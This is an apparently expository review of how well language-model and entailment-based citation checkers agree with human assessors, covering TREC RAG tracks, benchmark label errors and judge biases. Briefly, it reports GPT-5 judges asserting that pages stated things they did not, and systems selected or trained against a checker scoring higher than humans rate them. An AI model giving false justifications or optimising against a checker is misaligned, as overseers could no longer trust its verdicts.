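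There were two test sets. AttrEval-Simulation has 4,000 examples made in the same way from six other question-answering datasets. The researchers checked 50 of them and found that 84% had the right label. AttrEval-GenSearch has 242 examples from New Bing, Microsoft's AI search engine at the time, which they labelled by hand. They wrote new questions for it in 12 subject areas, so that models could not have seen them in training. The prompted models below had no worked examples:

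| Model | Method | Accuracy, simulated | Accuracy, New Bing | F1 for contradictions, New Bing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Prompted | 55.6% | 85.1% | 0.45 |
| ChatGPT | Prompted | 43.2% | 55.0% | 0.21 |
| Vicuna-13B | Prompted | 34.6% | 41.4% | 0.13 |
| Vicuna-13B | Fine-tuned | 66.0% | 72.1% | 0.38 |
| Flan-T5 3B | Fine-tuned | 55.7% | 75.2% | 0.44 |

Fine-tuning helped small models a lot. Vicuna led on the simulated examples, which resembled its training data, while GPT-4 led on real search answers from New Bing. The New Bing set is small but probably more informative, given the number of wrong labels in the simulated set. All the models were weak on contradictions and usually labelled them attributable, so they had a good chance of missing a wrong number. For example, GPT-4 accepted an average salary of $131,930 when the source gave $132,147.

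ChatGPT was 45% accurate on the New Bing set with a prompt written for citations, but 62% accurate with a plain inference prompt that asked whether a hypothesis followed from a premise. Yue and colleagues suggest that models' training had already included similar inference and fact-checking tasks.

*Attribute or Abstain* (2024) compared AttrScore with MiniCheck and the T5 checker from *TRUE* on hand-labelled answers from three datasets. MiniCheck did best on one dataset and the T5 checker on the other two.

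### Separate criteria and graded ratings

A citation can fail because the page is off topic or because it is on topic but doesn't support the claim, so Onweller and colleagues score relevance and factual support separately. Their program uses a report's formatting to extract each claim and its link without a language model, then fetches the cited page for the judge to read.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, give an example in which a report calls the Taylor series a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant, but it doesn't support the claim because it defines the series as an infinite sum.

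The two criteria are hard to separate in practice because the relevance prompt also covers whether the page provides supporting information, which is nearly the same as the support criterion. When six models judged 624 claims and their sources, they disagreed about relevance in 263 cases but about support in only 115. The disagreements about relevance most often involved pages that were on topic but didn't support the claim.

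Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, argue that support is too narrow a measure of citation quality. A film script may fully support a sentence about inertia, but a physics textbook would be a better source if the system had also retrieved one. On the other hand, a partly supportive citation may be the best available, and AutoAIS gives it no credit. Their judge therefore reads the user's question, the whole answer and every passage the system retrieved, including those it didn't cite. It works in three steps:

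1. It decides whether each sentence comes from the retrieved passages, the question, earlier sentences of the answer or the model's own knowledge. Only sentences based at least partly on the passages receive a rating.
2. It proposes edits to the citations, such as deleting a misleading one or adding missing evidence.
3. It rates the original citations from 1 to 5.

Human annotators followed the same steps for 1,200 answers, 1,000 of which served as the test set. CiteEval's automatic ratings, made with GPT-4o, correlated at 0.73 with the human ratings of individual sentences, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation was 0.41 for AutoAIS recall and 0.46 for GPT-4-turbo with AttrScore's labels. Proposing edits before rating worked better than rating directly or using ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

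This comparison favours CiteEval, because its judge had the same guidelines as the annotators while the older metrics measure only support. When the researchers left out sentences without citations, CiteEval's correlation fell to 0.47, barely above AttrScore's, though it kept a clearer lead in ranking the sentences. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from detecting missing citations. That is useful for comparing systems, but the ratings are less useful to an overseer who wants to know whether one source supports one sentence, since a 4 can mean either that some evidence is missing or that a citation is unnecessary.

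### Judges that look for more context

A source may support a claim even if the quoted part doesn't. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues gave the judge model every guideline section that the chatbot had read and asked it to copy out the missing evidence. It returned text for 94% of 2,607 partially supported claims. A program confirmed that the text was in the guidelines, but the judge model still decided whether it filled the gap.

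*CiteGuard* (2025) finds ordinary language model judges too limited for scientific citations, so it uses an agent that searches for more context. The agent searches Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, so its results depend on what that database covers.

Extra context can also distract a judge from the source. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges could tell if a cited document was still in force, using its text and a publisher's record of replaced documents. The judges did very well when the record was correct. When the researchers removed some entries, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations than when they had only the texts, usually without comment. When the researchers marked the record as unverified or incomplete, three of the four judges largely went back to relying on the texts, which again led to false alarms.

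### Panels of judges

Leung and colleagues used six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to help label their test data. All six gave the same label in 870 of 1,248 decisions about relevance and support. A human reviewer checked every decision but concentrated on the 378 disputed ones. On the disputed support decisions, each model matched the reviewer's final label only 43 to 67% of the time. Disagreement was therefore a useful sign that a citation needed human attention, though running six models costs much more than running one.

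A cheaper option is to run one model several times. Zhang and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts from the same judge, which reduces random variation but does not correct mistakes the judge makes every time.

### Comparison with entailment models

A judge can cost more to run than an entailment model because it may write a paragraph for every criterion, whereas an entailment model computes a score without generating text. The price per decision varied 49-fold among the eight judges that Leung and colleagues tested, and the more expensive ones were not reliably better. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* tested GPT models on only 3,000 samples because of the cost.

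Large language models used as judges can process a whole web page together with the question and the rest of the answer, though newer small checkers have narrowed this gap in context length.

A judge can give reasons for its verdict, but they may be false. Verma examined citations that GPT-5 had accepted even though they pointed to the wrong page. In about two thirds of them, GPT-5 wrote that the page expressly or explicitly stated something that wasn't there. For example, it attributed a legal principle about reading statements in context to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. Evidence copied from the source is safer than a free explanation because a program can search the source for it.

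An entailment model normally gives the same score each time it receives the same texts. A language model used as a judge usually chooses its words partly at random, so its verdict can change between runs. Yue and colleagues turned this randomness off, but results can still change if a company updates the model behind its service.

A large language model used as a judge can draw on facts from its training that aren't in the passage. It might accept the claim that George Harrison recorded part of *Wonderwall Music* in Bombay because this is true, even if the passage doesn't mention it. Yue and colleagues attributed 79% of ChatGPT's errors to overlooking the reference, and suggested that it may have relied on its own knowledge. Telling a judge to ignore outside knowledge only partly solves the problem, because checking some claims requires a little of it, as with the one about the length of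 the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy.

### Self-preference and shared errors

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own output over text by people or other models. *The Silent Judge* (2025) links it to models' ability to recognise their own style, and *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the style of an answer and the judge's later training affect it. A citation checker with this bias would be too lenient towards claims it had written. Yue and colleagues warned about this bias in 2023 because GPT-4 did best on answers from New Bing, which ran on GPT-4.

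A language model's judgment can depend more on who it believes wrote something than on the writing style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models rate sets of story constraints chosen from a shared list, which removed differences in writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each selection. When the researchers added labels, judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another's, even if the labels were false. The study did not test whether models can judge evidence for a claim, but hiding the author's name from a citation checker is an easy precaution.

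Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence and found no sign of self-preference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rated 60.5% of its own claims fully supported, 4.9 percentage points more than GPT-5-mini did, but the gap was larger, at 5.9 points, for claims by Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-5-mini rated slightly fewer of its own claims fully supported than DeepSeek did. However, DeepSeek had also selected which sentences counted as claims, and the researchers couldn't rule out self-preference at that stage.

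A judge that doesn't favour any model's writing may still pass a bad claim if it has learned the same falsehood as the model that wrote the claim, or tends to miss the same detail. Shared errors also reduce the benefit of using a panel of judges. Suppose three judges each wrongly accept 20% of bad citations. A majority vote accepts 10.4% of them if the judges' errors are independent (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³), but still accepts 20% if the judges all make the same errors.

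Using models from different companies may help, but it doesn't guarantee that their judgments are independent. With Verma's baseline prompt, none of the fourteen configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google caught more than 61% of the wrong-page citations to court opinions. This suggests a common weakness, though the models may have missed different citations. Of the eight judges that Leung and colleagues compared, the two that agreed most often were one from OpenAI and one from Google.

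## Annotation studies: how far human assessors agree with each other and with a language model

The human labels used to evaluate checkers contain mistakes, and some citations are so borderline that careful readers disagree about them. If two assessors agree on 85% of citations, no checker can match both of them on the other 15%. A checker that also agrees with one assessor on 85% of citations might be as good as a person, or it might make different mistakes from the ones a person would make.

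### Trained assessors in the AIS study

Rashkin and colleagues tested the AIS procedure with nine full-time annotators in Hyderabad, India, who had no background in linguistics. In a training pilot of 50 to 100 items, the annotators wrote a justification for every rating, which helped the researchers find common mistakes and revise the guidelines. The annotators then collected hard cases for the researchers to settle, and a lead on their team audited samples of the finished work. The average time to rate a conversational answer fell from over six minutes in the pilot, which included writing the justification, to 73 seconds by the end. News summaries still took more than four minutes because the source was a whole article.

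Five annotators judged each item. The table shows the share of rating pairs that agreed and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa that works with more than two raters.

| Dataset | What the annotators judged | Agreement on support | Alpha, support | Alpha, interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC | Answers in a conversation, against a retrieved passage | 89% | 0.76 | 0.91 |
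| Wizard of Wikipedia | Replies in a conversation, against one Wikipedia sentence | 88% | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| CNN/DailyMail | News summaries, against the article | 89% | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| ToTTo | Descriptions of a table, against the table | 92% | 0.74 | 0.84 |

About one in ten pairs of ratings conflicted, even though the annotators had trained for the task and only had to answer yes or no. The figures leave out some of the hardest items, because annotators could flag items with garbled text or a source that needed expert knowledge.

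Annotators who agree with each other can still be wrong, or at least more lenient than the guidelines intend. To check for this, two of the researchers rated 50 items from each of two datasets and discussed them until they reached a consensus. The annotators' individual ratings of support matched this consensus 86% of the time for news summaries (alpha 0.61) and 78% for QReCC (alpha 0.54). Most disagreements involved vague sources or outputs, which the annotators tended to accept and the researchers rejected. For example, one answer said that John Mayer had created a charity, and the passage named the founder only as "mayer". The annotators accepted the citation, but the researchers rejected it because it wasn't clear which Mayer the passage meant. The two groups agreed no more often than chance on whether a summary was interpretable at all (alpha −0.04).

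Training seems to matter a lot. In a later test of different task designs, untrained annotators rated 200 summaries, including the 50 that the researchers had rated. Their majority answer matched the researchers' rating on only 26 to 31 of the 50, depending on the design. But every design produced the same ranking of the summarisation models, so labels that are unreliable for single items can still be good enough to compare systems.

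### GPT-4o and the TREC 2024 assessors

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a yearly evaluation in which research teams run their systems on the same questions and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) pays for human assessment. Its RAG track covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds documents and writes an answer from them. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared how the NIST assessors and GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, judged the citations in 45 submissions.

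The 36 topics came from Bing search logs and had no single short answer. One was how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but the budget covered checking only the first, which was typically 500 to 1,000 characters long. The assessors made 10,907 judgments, labelling each sentence "full support", "partial support" or "no support". GPT-4o received the same three options and a version of the "according to" test, and returned a label without an explanation.

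For 22 topics, the assessors worked from scratch. For the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's label and could keep or change it. They gave the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time from scratch and 72% of the time when they could see its label. This is how the 6,742 judgments from scratch break down, with some cells calculated from the published totals:

| Assessor's label | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none | Total |
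|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% | 40.8% |
| Partial | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% | 24.5% |
| None | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% | 34.7% |

GPT-4o was more lenient than the human assessor. It gave a higher label in 31% of cases and a lower one in 13%. In the most common disagreement, GPT-4o labeled a citation as partial support and the assessor labeled it as no support.

GPT-4o and the human assessors agreed 56% of the time. They would have agreed 34% of the time if each had assigned labels at random with the same frequencies, so kappa is about 0.33. Some of the disagreement involves the middle label, "partial". Merging it with "none", as AIS does, raises agreement to 74% and kappa to 0.47. With the merged labels, GPT-4o still accepted 27% of the citations that the assessors thought lacked full support, and rejected 25% of those they thought had it.

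Agreement on whole systems was much better. Thakur and colleagues scored each system by averaging over its citations, counting full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. They ranked the systems once by the assessors' labels and once by GPT-4o's, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. All the values were above 0.79, so roughly 90% of pairs were in the same order.

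Tau can be high even when GPT-4o and the assessors often disagree about single citations. Each system had about 150 citations in the from-scratch condition, so many random errors cancelled out. GPT-4o was more lenient, giving citations an average score of 0.64 compared with the assessors' 0.53, but this affected the ranking less than the scores because most scores rose together. Averages help with choosing between two search systems, but not with checking whether a particular sentence has support.

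### Re-judging the disagreements

Thakur and colleagues then tried to find out which was right when GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed. They drew about 15 disagreements at random from each topic, 537 in all, and asked another person to judge them from scratch. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model also judged them, using the same prompt as GPT-4o.

| Comparison on the disputed citations | Originally judged from scratch | Originally judged with GPT-4o's label shown |
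|---|---|---|
| New judge and GPT-4o | 51% agreement, kappa 0.29 | 52% agreement, kappa 0.27 |
| New judge and original assessor | 31% agreement, kappa −0.03 | 37% agreement, kappa 0.07 |
| Llama and GPT-4o | kappa 0.60 | kappa 0.46 |
| Llama and original assessor | kappa −0.20 | kappa −0.06 |

Some of the assessors' errors were oversights. One sentence said that Swift and Joe Jonas's romance was age-appropriate because both were 19. The passage gave both ages and called the romance "perfectly age-appropriate", but the assessor marked the sentence as having no support. Assessors tended to miss statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. Occasionally they marked a sentence as fully supported when the passage contained nothing relevant, and Thakur and colleagues suspect that they were relying on what they already knew about the topic.

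GPT-4o made different mistakes. It sometimes treated related terms, such as police and security specialists, as equivalent. It sometimes missed the last part of a sentence and rated the whole sentence as fully supported. It also rated passages as partial support when they shared a theme with the sentence but didn't support any of it.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that language models "can be a reliable alternative" to human judges of support. Their results give some reason to think that GPT-4o was as accurate as the NIST assessors, but the kappas make that evidence look stronger than it is. The sample contained only citations on which GPT-4o and the assessor disagreed, so whenever the new judge agreed with one of them, the other was necessarily counted as wrong. This lowers the kappa of whichever one the new judge agreed with less often, and can easily make it negative.

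GPT-4o's advantage is smaller over the full set of citations. GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed on 44% of the citations judged from scratch. If the disputed sample was typical, the new judge would have agreed with GPT-4o about 9 percentage points more often than with the assessors overall (0.44 × (51 − 31)). The other 56% of citations don't affect this gap, because GPT-4o and the assessors gave them the same label. Nobody re-judged those citations, so any errors GPT-4o and the assessors shared remain unknown.

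The result also depends on one new judge, who was more lenient than either side and marked half of the disputed citations as full support. The original assessors had marked 47% of them as no support. A stricter judge might well have agreed with the assessors more often.

An earlier paper, *Long-form Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024) by Jerry Wei and colleagues, settled disagreements in a similar way. It introduced SAFE, a system that splits an answer into facts and searches the web for evidence on each. When the researchers examined cases where SAFE and human annotators disagreed, they found SAFE right more often. This result has the same limitation, because the comparison leaves out mistakes that SAFE and the annotators both made. SAFE also judged facts against search results it had found itself, which is a different task from checking a given citation.

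### Can GPT-4o's labels replace the assessors'?

The rise in agreement from 56% to 72% is weak evidence that GPT-4o's labels were good, because assessors who see a label may shift their judgement towards it (*anchoring*). People also often rely too much on advice from AI systems. Thakur and colleagues observe that these assessors usually accepted GPT-4o's label unless it was obviously wrong.

The two conditions also used different topics, so some of the rise could come from easier citations. GPT-4o's labels show little sign of this. It labeled 46% of citations "full support" in the from-scratch topics and 49% in the others, and labeled 18% and 19%, respectively, "no support." This makes anchoring the more likely explanation, though similar totals can hide differences in difficulty. A cleaner test would have randomly assigned the same citations to assessors who saw GPT-4o's labels and assessors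 who didn't.

When the assessors changed one of GPT-4o's labels, the new judge agreed with the assessor 37% of the time and with GPT-4o 52% of the time. If the assessors had changed only clear mistakes, the new judge should have backed most of their changes. Either they made many poor corrections or these citations were hard for anyone to classify. No two assessors labeled the same random sample of citations, so the data can't distinguish these explanations or show whether 56% agreement is worse than two NIST assessors would achieve with each other.

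Llama's agreement with GPT-4o (kappa 0.60) doesn't confirm that GPT-4o was right. The two models had the same prompt, and both labeled about half of the disputed citations as partial support, far more than either human judge did. They may agree because both tend to choose the middle label. An overseer who used Llama to check GPT-4o's verdicts would find much more agreement than a human judge would.

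To replace a human assessor, a language model must do more than rank systems similarly, and statisticians have developed formal tests for whether it can. The TREC study supports using GPT-4o only to compare whole systems similar to these 45, with people still checking a sample of its labels.

### The 2025 TREC tracks

TREC repeated the comparison in 2025 with longer questions and GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights. Based on 17 questions, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, call the model "a reliable surrogate" for NIST assessors at the level of whole systems. They saw more variation within individual questions, though.

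GPT-OSS gave nearly every submission a higher score than the assessors did, as GPT-4o had done the year before. The gap varied a lot between submissions, which affected the ranking. The best submission got 0.84 from the assessors and 0.95 from GPT-OSS, and came first on both lists. Another got 0.48 from the assessors and 0.79 from GPT-OSS, which moved it from 17th place to 6th. The overall correlation can therefore be strong even when the score for a particular system is far off.

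Another 2025 track, RAGTIME, tested reports based on news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Its organisers planned to use only human labels for citations in the shorter reports. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) reports that an error in distributing the work left 7,961 of the 25,032 citations unlabelled, and that OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini labelled them instead.

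Lawrie and colleagues validated GPT-5 Mini on a balanced sample of 1,000 citations that people had already judged. Precision was 0.815 and recall was 0.814, so the model misjudged roughly 19% of the supported citations and a similar share of the unsupported ones. They describe this accuracy as lower than they would like, but similar to the agreement they found when they checked a small sample of the assessors' labels. That comparison casts doubt on the human labels as much as it supports GPT-5 Mini, and they call for more work on how reliable the labels are.

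The ranking of systems depended heavily on how citations with missing labels were treated. When Lawrie and colleagues assumed that none of these citations supported their sentences, the ranking stayed close to the one with GPT-5 Mini's labels (tau 0.91), but it changed a great deal when they assumed that all of them did (tau 0.48). GPT-5 Mini had evidently passed few of these citations, which they attributed to its strictness. But its nearly equal precision and recall imply that it passed about as many citations in the validation sample as people did. The citations with missing labels may therefore have been worse than average, or the scoring rule may have had some effect, since a sentence counted as supported only if all its citations fully supported it.

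RAGTIME also tested a fully automatic evaluation program, Auto-ARGUE, with Meta's Llama 3 70B as the judge. The tau between its ranking of systems on sentence support and the mostly human ranking was 0.66, which means the two rankings disagreed on the order of about one pair of systems in six. Some of Auto-ARGUE's scores were far higher than the mostly human ones. In one submission, 97% of sentences were supported according to Auto-ARGUE, compared with 48% according to the mostly human labels.

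### Agreement with more recent judges

Several small studies from 2026 found closer agreement on single claims than the TREC study did. In the test by Zhang and colleagues on clinical guidelines, both annotators accepted all 30 claims that the judge had rated fully supported. Almost all the disagreements were between full and partial support, or between partial and no support. The annotators' acceptance of all 30 claims suggests that the judge makes few false acceptances, but the sample is small. If 5% of the judge's passes were wrong, a sample of 30 would still contain no wrong ones about one time in five.

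The short quotes were also easier to judge than the TREC passages, and the annotators knew the standard well because they were members of the research team.

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) shows that a model's measured agreement with humans can depend on the choice of annotator. Two annotators labelled the same 49 claims and agreed on 88% of them. Each then labelled more claims separately, for a total of about 100 each, and these labels were compared with the verdicts of several models. The models agreed with the first annotator on 80% to 90% of claims, and with the second more often. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 of 102 claims that the first annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly. Whether these 12 are false rejections depends on how strictly the overseer wants the rule applied.

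Experts don't necessarily agree with a language model more often than non-experts do. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers assessed 80 claims from research reports. They agreed with a language-model judge in 69% of cases on whether the cited sources fully supported the claim, and in 75% on whether an individual citation supported it. Excluding one system whose claims were often hard to interpret raised these figures to 75% and 81%. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to unclear claims. Excluding such claims fits the AIS rule that a sentence must be interpretable before assessors judge its support, but a checker in real use can't leave out a system because its claims are unclear.

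### Errors in benchmark labels

Disagreement among assessors also affects the benchmarks that developers use to compare checkers. Each example usually has one label, which the benchmark treats as correct. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for wrong and ambiguous labels in 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact. They narrowed down the examples in three steps:

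1. Four language models judged every example and gave their reasons. In 40% of the examples, at least one model disagreed with the benchmark's label.
2. GPT-4o-mini checked the reasoning with three separate prompts, which covered completeness, logical coherence and faithfulness. Only examples that passed all three went further, which left 344.
3. Two members of the research team read each of these with the model's reasoning. They decided whether the reasoning was correct and whether any point was debatable.

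The reviewers initially agreed on only 52% of the 344 examples, so they rechecked many of the conflicts to rule out careless mistakes. They ultimately judged 117 labels wrong (6.7% of the full set of examples) and 159 ambiguous (9.1%). In the other 68 cases, the benchmark was right and the model was wrong. A model's well-argued objection to a label was therefore usually a good reason to recheck it.

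Most of the ambiguity came from the texts themselves. In 38% of the ambiguous examples, the source was incomplete or indirect, for instance giving only part of a person's name, as in the John Mayer case. In 30%, a word or sentence had several reasonable meanings. Another 20% depended on outside knowledge, such as whether a reader knows that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United, and 10% on how much rounding to allow. Better training of assessors can't fully remove such disagreements, though guidelines could settle some by convention.

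Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples and scored nine checkers again. These were the top five on the original labels:

| Checker | Macro-F1, original labels | Macro-F1, revised labels | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1 → 1 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2 → 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3 → 2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reasoning version | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4 → 3 |
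| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning version | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5 → 4 |

The method probably favours large general models somewhat. Reviewers saw an example only if a model's verdict had differed from its label, and they read the model's argument before deciding. Every correction therefore moved a label towards the verdict of at least one of the four models. Seo and colleagues left those four out of the ranking, but o1 and Claude may be more likely than MiniCheck-7B, a small checker with its own specialised training, to give the same verdicts as those four. The results show that label errors can change a ranking, but they are weaker evidence that the revised ranking is correct.

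The same selection helps explain why o1 had a macro-F1 of only 9.4 against the original labels on the ambiguous examples, below the 13.5 of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. An example could enter this set only if a strong model had disagreed with its label, so similar models were bound to score badly. Seo and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks label borderline cases inconsistently, which may also be true.

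Seo and colleagues point out that the combined figure of 16% wrong or ambiguous labels doesn't apply to the original benchmarks as a whole. They had first used a language model to filter out unclear claims, which removed about 42% of the examples, and then balanced the number of supported and unsupported examples. The true share in this sample could also be higher than 16%, because reviewers never saw examples where all four models accepted a wrong label.

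The unsupported labels changed most. In the sample from AggreFact-CNN, the number of examples labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21 because reviewers relabelled some and set others aside as ambiguous. The few unsupported claims in this dataset strongly affect scores on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, so label errors could easily account for the small gaps between the leading checkers.

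## Benchmark studies: how closely checkers match human labels

A benchmark for citation checkers is a set of claims and passages that people have labelled. A checker's score measures how often its verdicts match those labels, some of which are wrong. The score is also an average over one collection of claims, so it can be a poor guide to how the checker will do on other sources or on text from a different AI system.

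### Single citations and whole systems

As the TREC results showed, a checker can agree with people much better about whole systems (the system level) than about single citations (the item level), because opposite mistakes cancel out in a system's average. Suppose a checker grades 100 citations from each of three systems:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good citations | 80 | 60 | 80 |
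| Good citations that the checker flags | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Bad citations that it passes | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| All citations that it passes | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Verdicts that match the human label | 80% | 70% | 70% |

The checker misjudges 20 of System A's citations and 30 of System B's, but it gives both systems exactly the right score because its errors cancel out. System C is as good as A, but the checker is stricter with C, perhaps because C paraphrases more, and so scores it no higher than B.

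A checker's item-level error depends on the sum of its two kinds of mistake, accepting unsupported claims and rejecting supported ones, while the error in a system's score depends on the difference between them. A checker can therefore rank systems well if the two kinds of mistake roughly cancel out, or if they shift every system's score by about the same amount.

### Early tests of entailment models

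The best-known system-level result is from 2022. Bohnet and colleagues had five trained raters judge each system's answers to 1,000 questions and took the majority verdict. The systems' human scores had a correlation of 0.96 with their AutoAIS scores, but only 0.45 with scores based on matching a reference answer. AutoAIS agreed less closely with the raters on single answers, and the level of agreement varied from system to system.

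Even a correlation of 0.96 leaves room for misleading comparisons, because the systems' human scores ranged widely, from 26% to 66%. AutoAIS scored all six systems that found their sources by keyword search 2 to 7 percentage points lower than the human raters did, but it was usually much closer for systems that used neural search. For example, among systems that answered first and looked for a source afterwards, raters gave one with keyword search 48.6% and one with neural search 49.4%, while AutoAIS gave them 41.9% and 48.5%. A developer who relied on AutoAIS would have seen a 6.6-point advantage for neural search, compared with 0.8 points in the human scores.

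Gao and colleagues checked ALCE's citation scores against human judgments in 2023. The checker's verdicts matched the human ones 85.1% of the time for citation recall (kappa 0.70) and 77.6% for citation precision (kappa 0.53). The systems ranked in the same order under human and automatic scoring, but there were only three, and one was far behind the others on both.

Both studies also found that a checker's scores become less trustworthy once a system uses the checker to choose its output. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On one set of questions, this raised the automatic score by 8.6 points, from 75.3 to 83.9, but the human score by only 4.6, from 74.7 to 79.3. Choosing the highest-scoring answer also favors answers that the checker wrongly accepts. Bohnet and colleagues saw the same effect when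 they used AutoAIS to choose among 50 passages. The human scores improved, but by less than the AutoAIS scores suggested. Training a system to score well on a checker carries the same risk.

Most questions in these tests were about general knowledge. For *EXPERTQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited 484 people with formal education and at least three years' work experience in one of 32 fields. These experts wrote questions from their own work, such as how a voice teacher should help a teenager whose voice hasn't deepened. Bing Chat and five set-ups built on GPT-4 generated answers, and the experts judged the answers to their own questions sentence by sentence.

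The precision and recall figures below are for good citations, meaning those that the expert accepted.

| How the system got its citations | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 read Google results, then answered | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 read pages from a fixed web archive, then answered | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 answered, then a program searched the archive | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Bing Chat | 0.97 | 0.26 |
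| GPT-4 answered, then a program searched Google | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 wrote web addresses from memory | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| All | 0.88 | 0.38 |

AutoAIS rejected 62% of the citations that the experts accepted, and its strictness depended heavily on the system. Malaviya and colleagues also looked only at claims that needed a citation and that the expert judged fully supported. A perfect checker would give every system a score of 1 on these claims, but AutoAIS's scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.78 across the systems in the table. This is the same problem as with System C above, but here it is large enough to make system-level scores unreliable too.

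AutoAIS rejected some claims because it lacked background knowledge. For example, it rejected a claim that calcium carbonate raises the pH of water because the source stated only that alkalis do, while the expert knew that calcium carbonate is an alkali. It rejected other claims because they relied on several sources together. Long sources made this problem worse because the program shortened them to the two sentences with the highest entailment scores.

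Further training on part of the ExpertQA data raised recall to 0.91 and lowered precision only to 0.82. Much of the original gap therefore came from a difference in standards, which a checker can learn from examples. But each label came from a single expert, so the checker may have partly learned how lenient these particular experts were.

### Information that the checker never received

A checker can also disagree with the human label because the person saw more of the source. Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied this in *AttributionBench*, using data from seven earlier collections. Four supplied both training and test examples: ExpertQA, a Stanford study of AI search engines, the answers from Bohnet and colleagues, and a set of long answers to everyday questions. The other three were used only for testing and covered conversations, answers based on Wikipedia, and the New Bing examples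 behind AttrScore. Li and colleagues reduced all labels to "attributable" and "not attributable" and kept equal numbers of each.

| Checker | Macro-F1, four familiar datasets | Macro-F1, three unseen datasets | Macro-F1, ExpertQA alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 checker from *TRUE*, no further training | 72.2 | 80.5 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4, prompted to reason first | 73.3 | 78.9 | 59.2 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 77.7 | 81.9 | 61.1 |
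| Flan-UL2 (20 billion parameters), fine-tuned | 78.5 | 81.0 | 61.6 |

When the classes are the same size, a macro-F1 of about 80% means that roughly one verdict in five is wrong. GPT-4, then the strongest model available, did not clearly outperform an older entailment model. These scores are out of date, but the reasons for the errors are still relevant.

Li and colleagues examined 321 mistakes that GPT-3.5 made when prompted to reason step by step, taking up to 50 from each dataset. They attributed 66.0% of the mistakes to fine details. When the model wrongly accepted a claim in this group, it had usually overlooked something in the claim or drawn an inference that the passage didn't justify. For example, it accepted that a man had become a traitor to his party because the passage reported that he fell out of favour with the regime. When it wrongly rejected a claim, it had usually misread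 a detail in the passage or failed to make an inference that people find easy.

Another 26.8% of the errors arose because the annotators and the model saw different information. The annotators had often read the whole web page and the earlier sentences of the answer, while the model received only a short extract that an annotator had copied out. The extract was ambiguous or needed more context in 15.6% of the errors. In the other 11.2%, Li and colleagues thought the label didn't fit the extract at all.

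An example from the second group shows how hard such diagnoses are. The claim is that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. The extract mentions a possible return in 2026 and places Ireland's last appearance 24 years before that. GPT-3.5 rejected the claim, and Li and colleagues agreed that it could not be inferred from the extract. But 24 years before 2026 is 2002, so the original label looks right and the model missed the subtraction.

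Giving a checker more context doesn't always improve its accuracy. When Li and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 the user's question or the full answer, its scores stayed level or fell. The model sometimes rejected a well-supported claim because the passage didn't answer the question. Providing the full web page is more likely to bring checkers closer to human labels, and newer checkers can read a whole page. But a benchmark that distributes only extracts will still count a checker as wrong when the deciding sentence was elsewhere on the page.

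### Checkers with similar scores

Two checkers can have nearly the same benchmark score and still flag different claims. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five checkers on LLM-AggreFact's development data: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and two smaller MiniCheck models. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4-turbo had the highest average balanced accuracies, at 77.4% and 76.2%. On five of the 14 datasets (counting the four original parts of one dataset separately), fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one of these two were flagged by both. A developer who used only one of them to study a system's errors would have seen a partly arbitrary selection of those errors.

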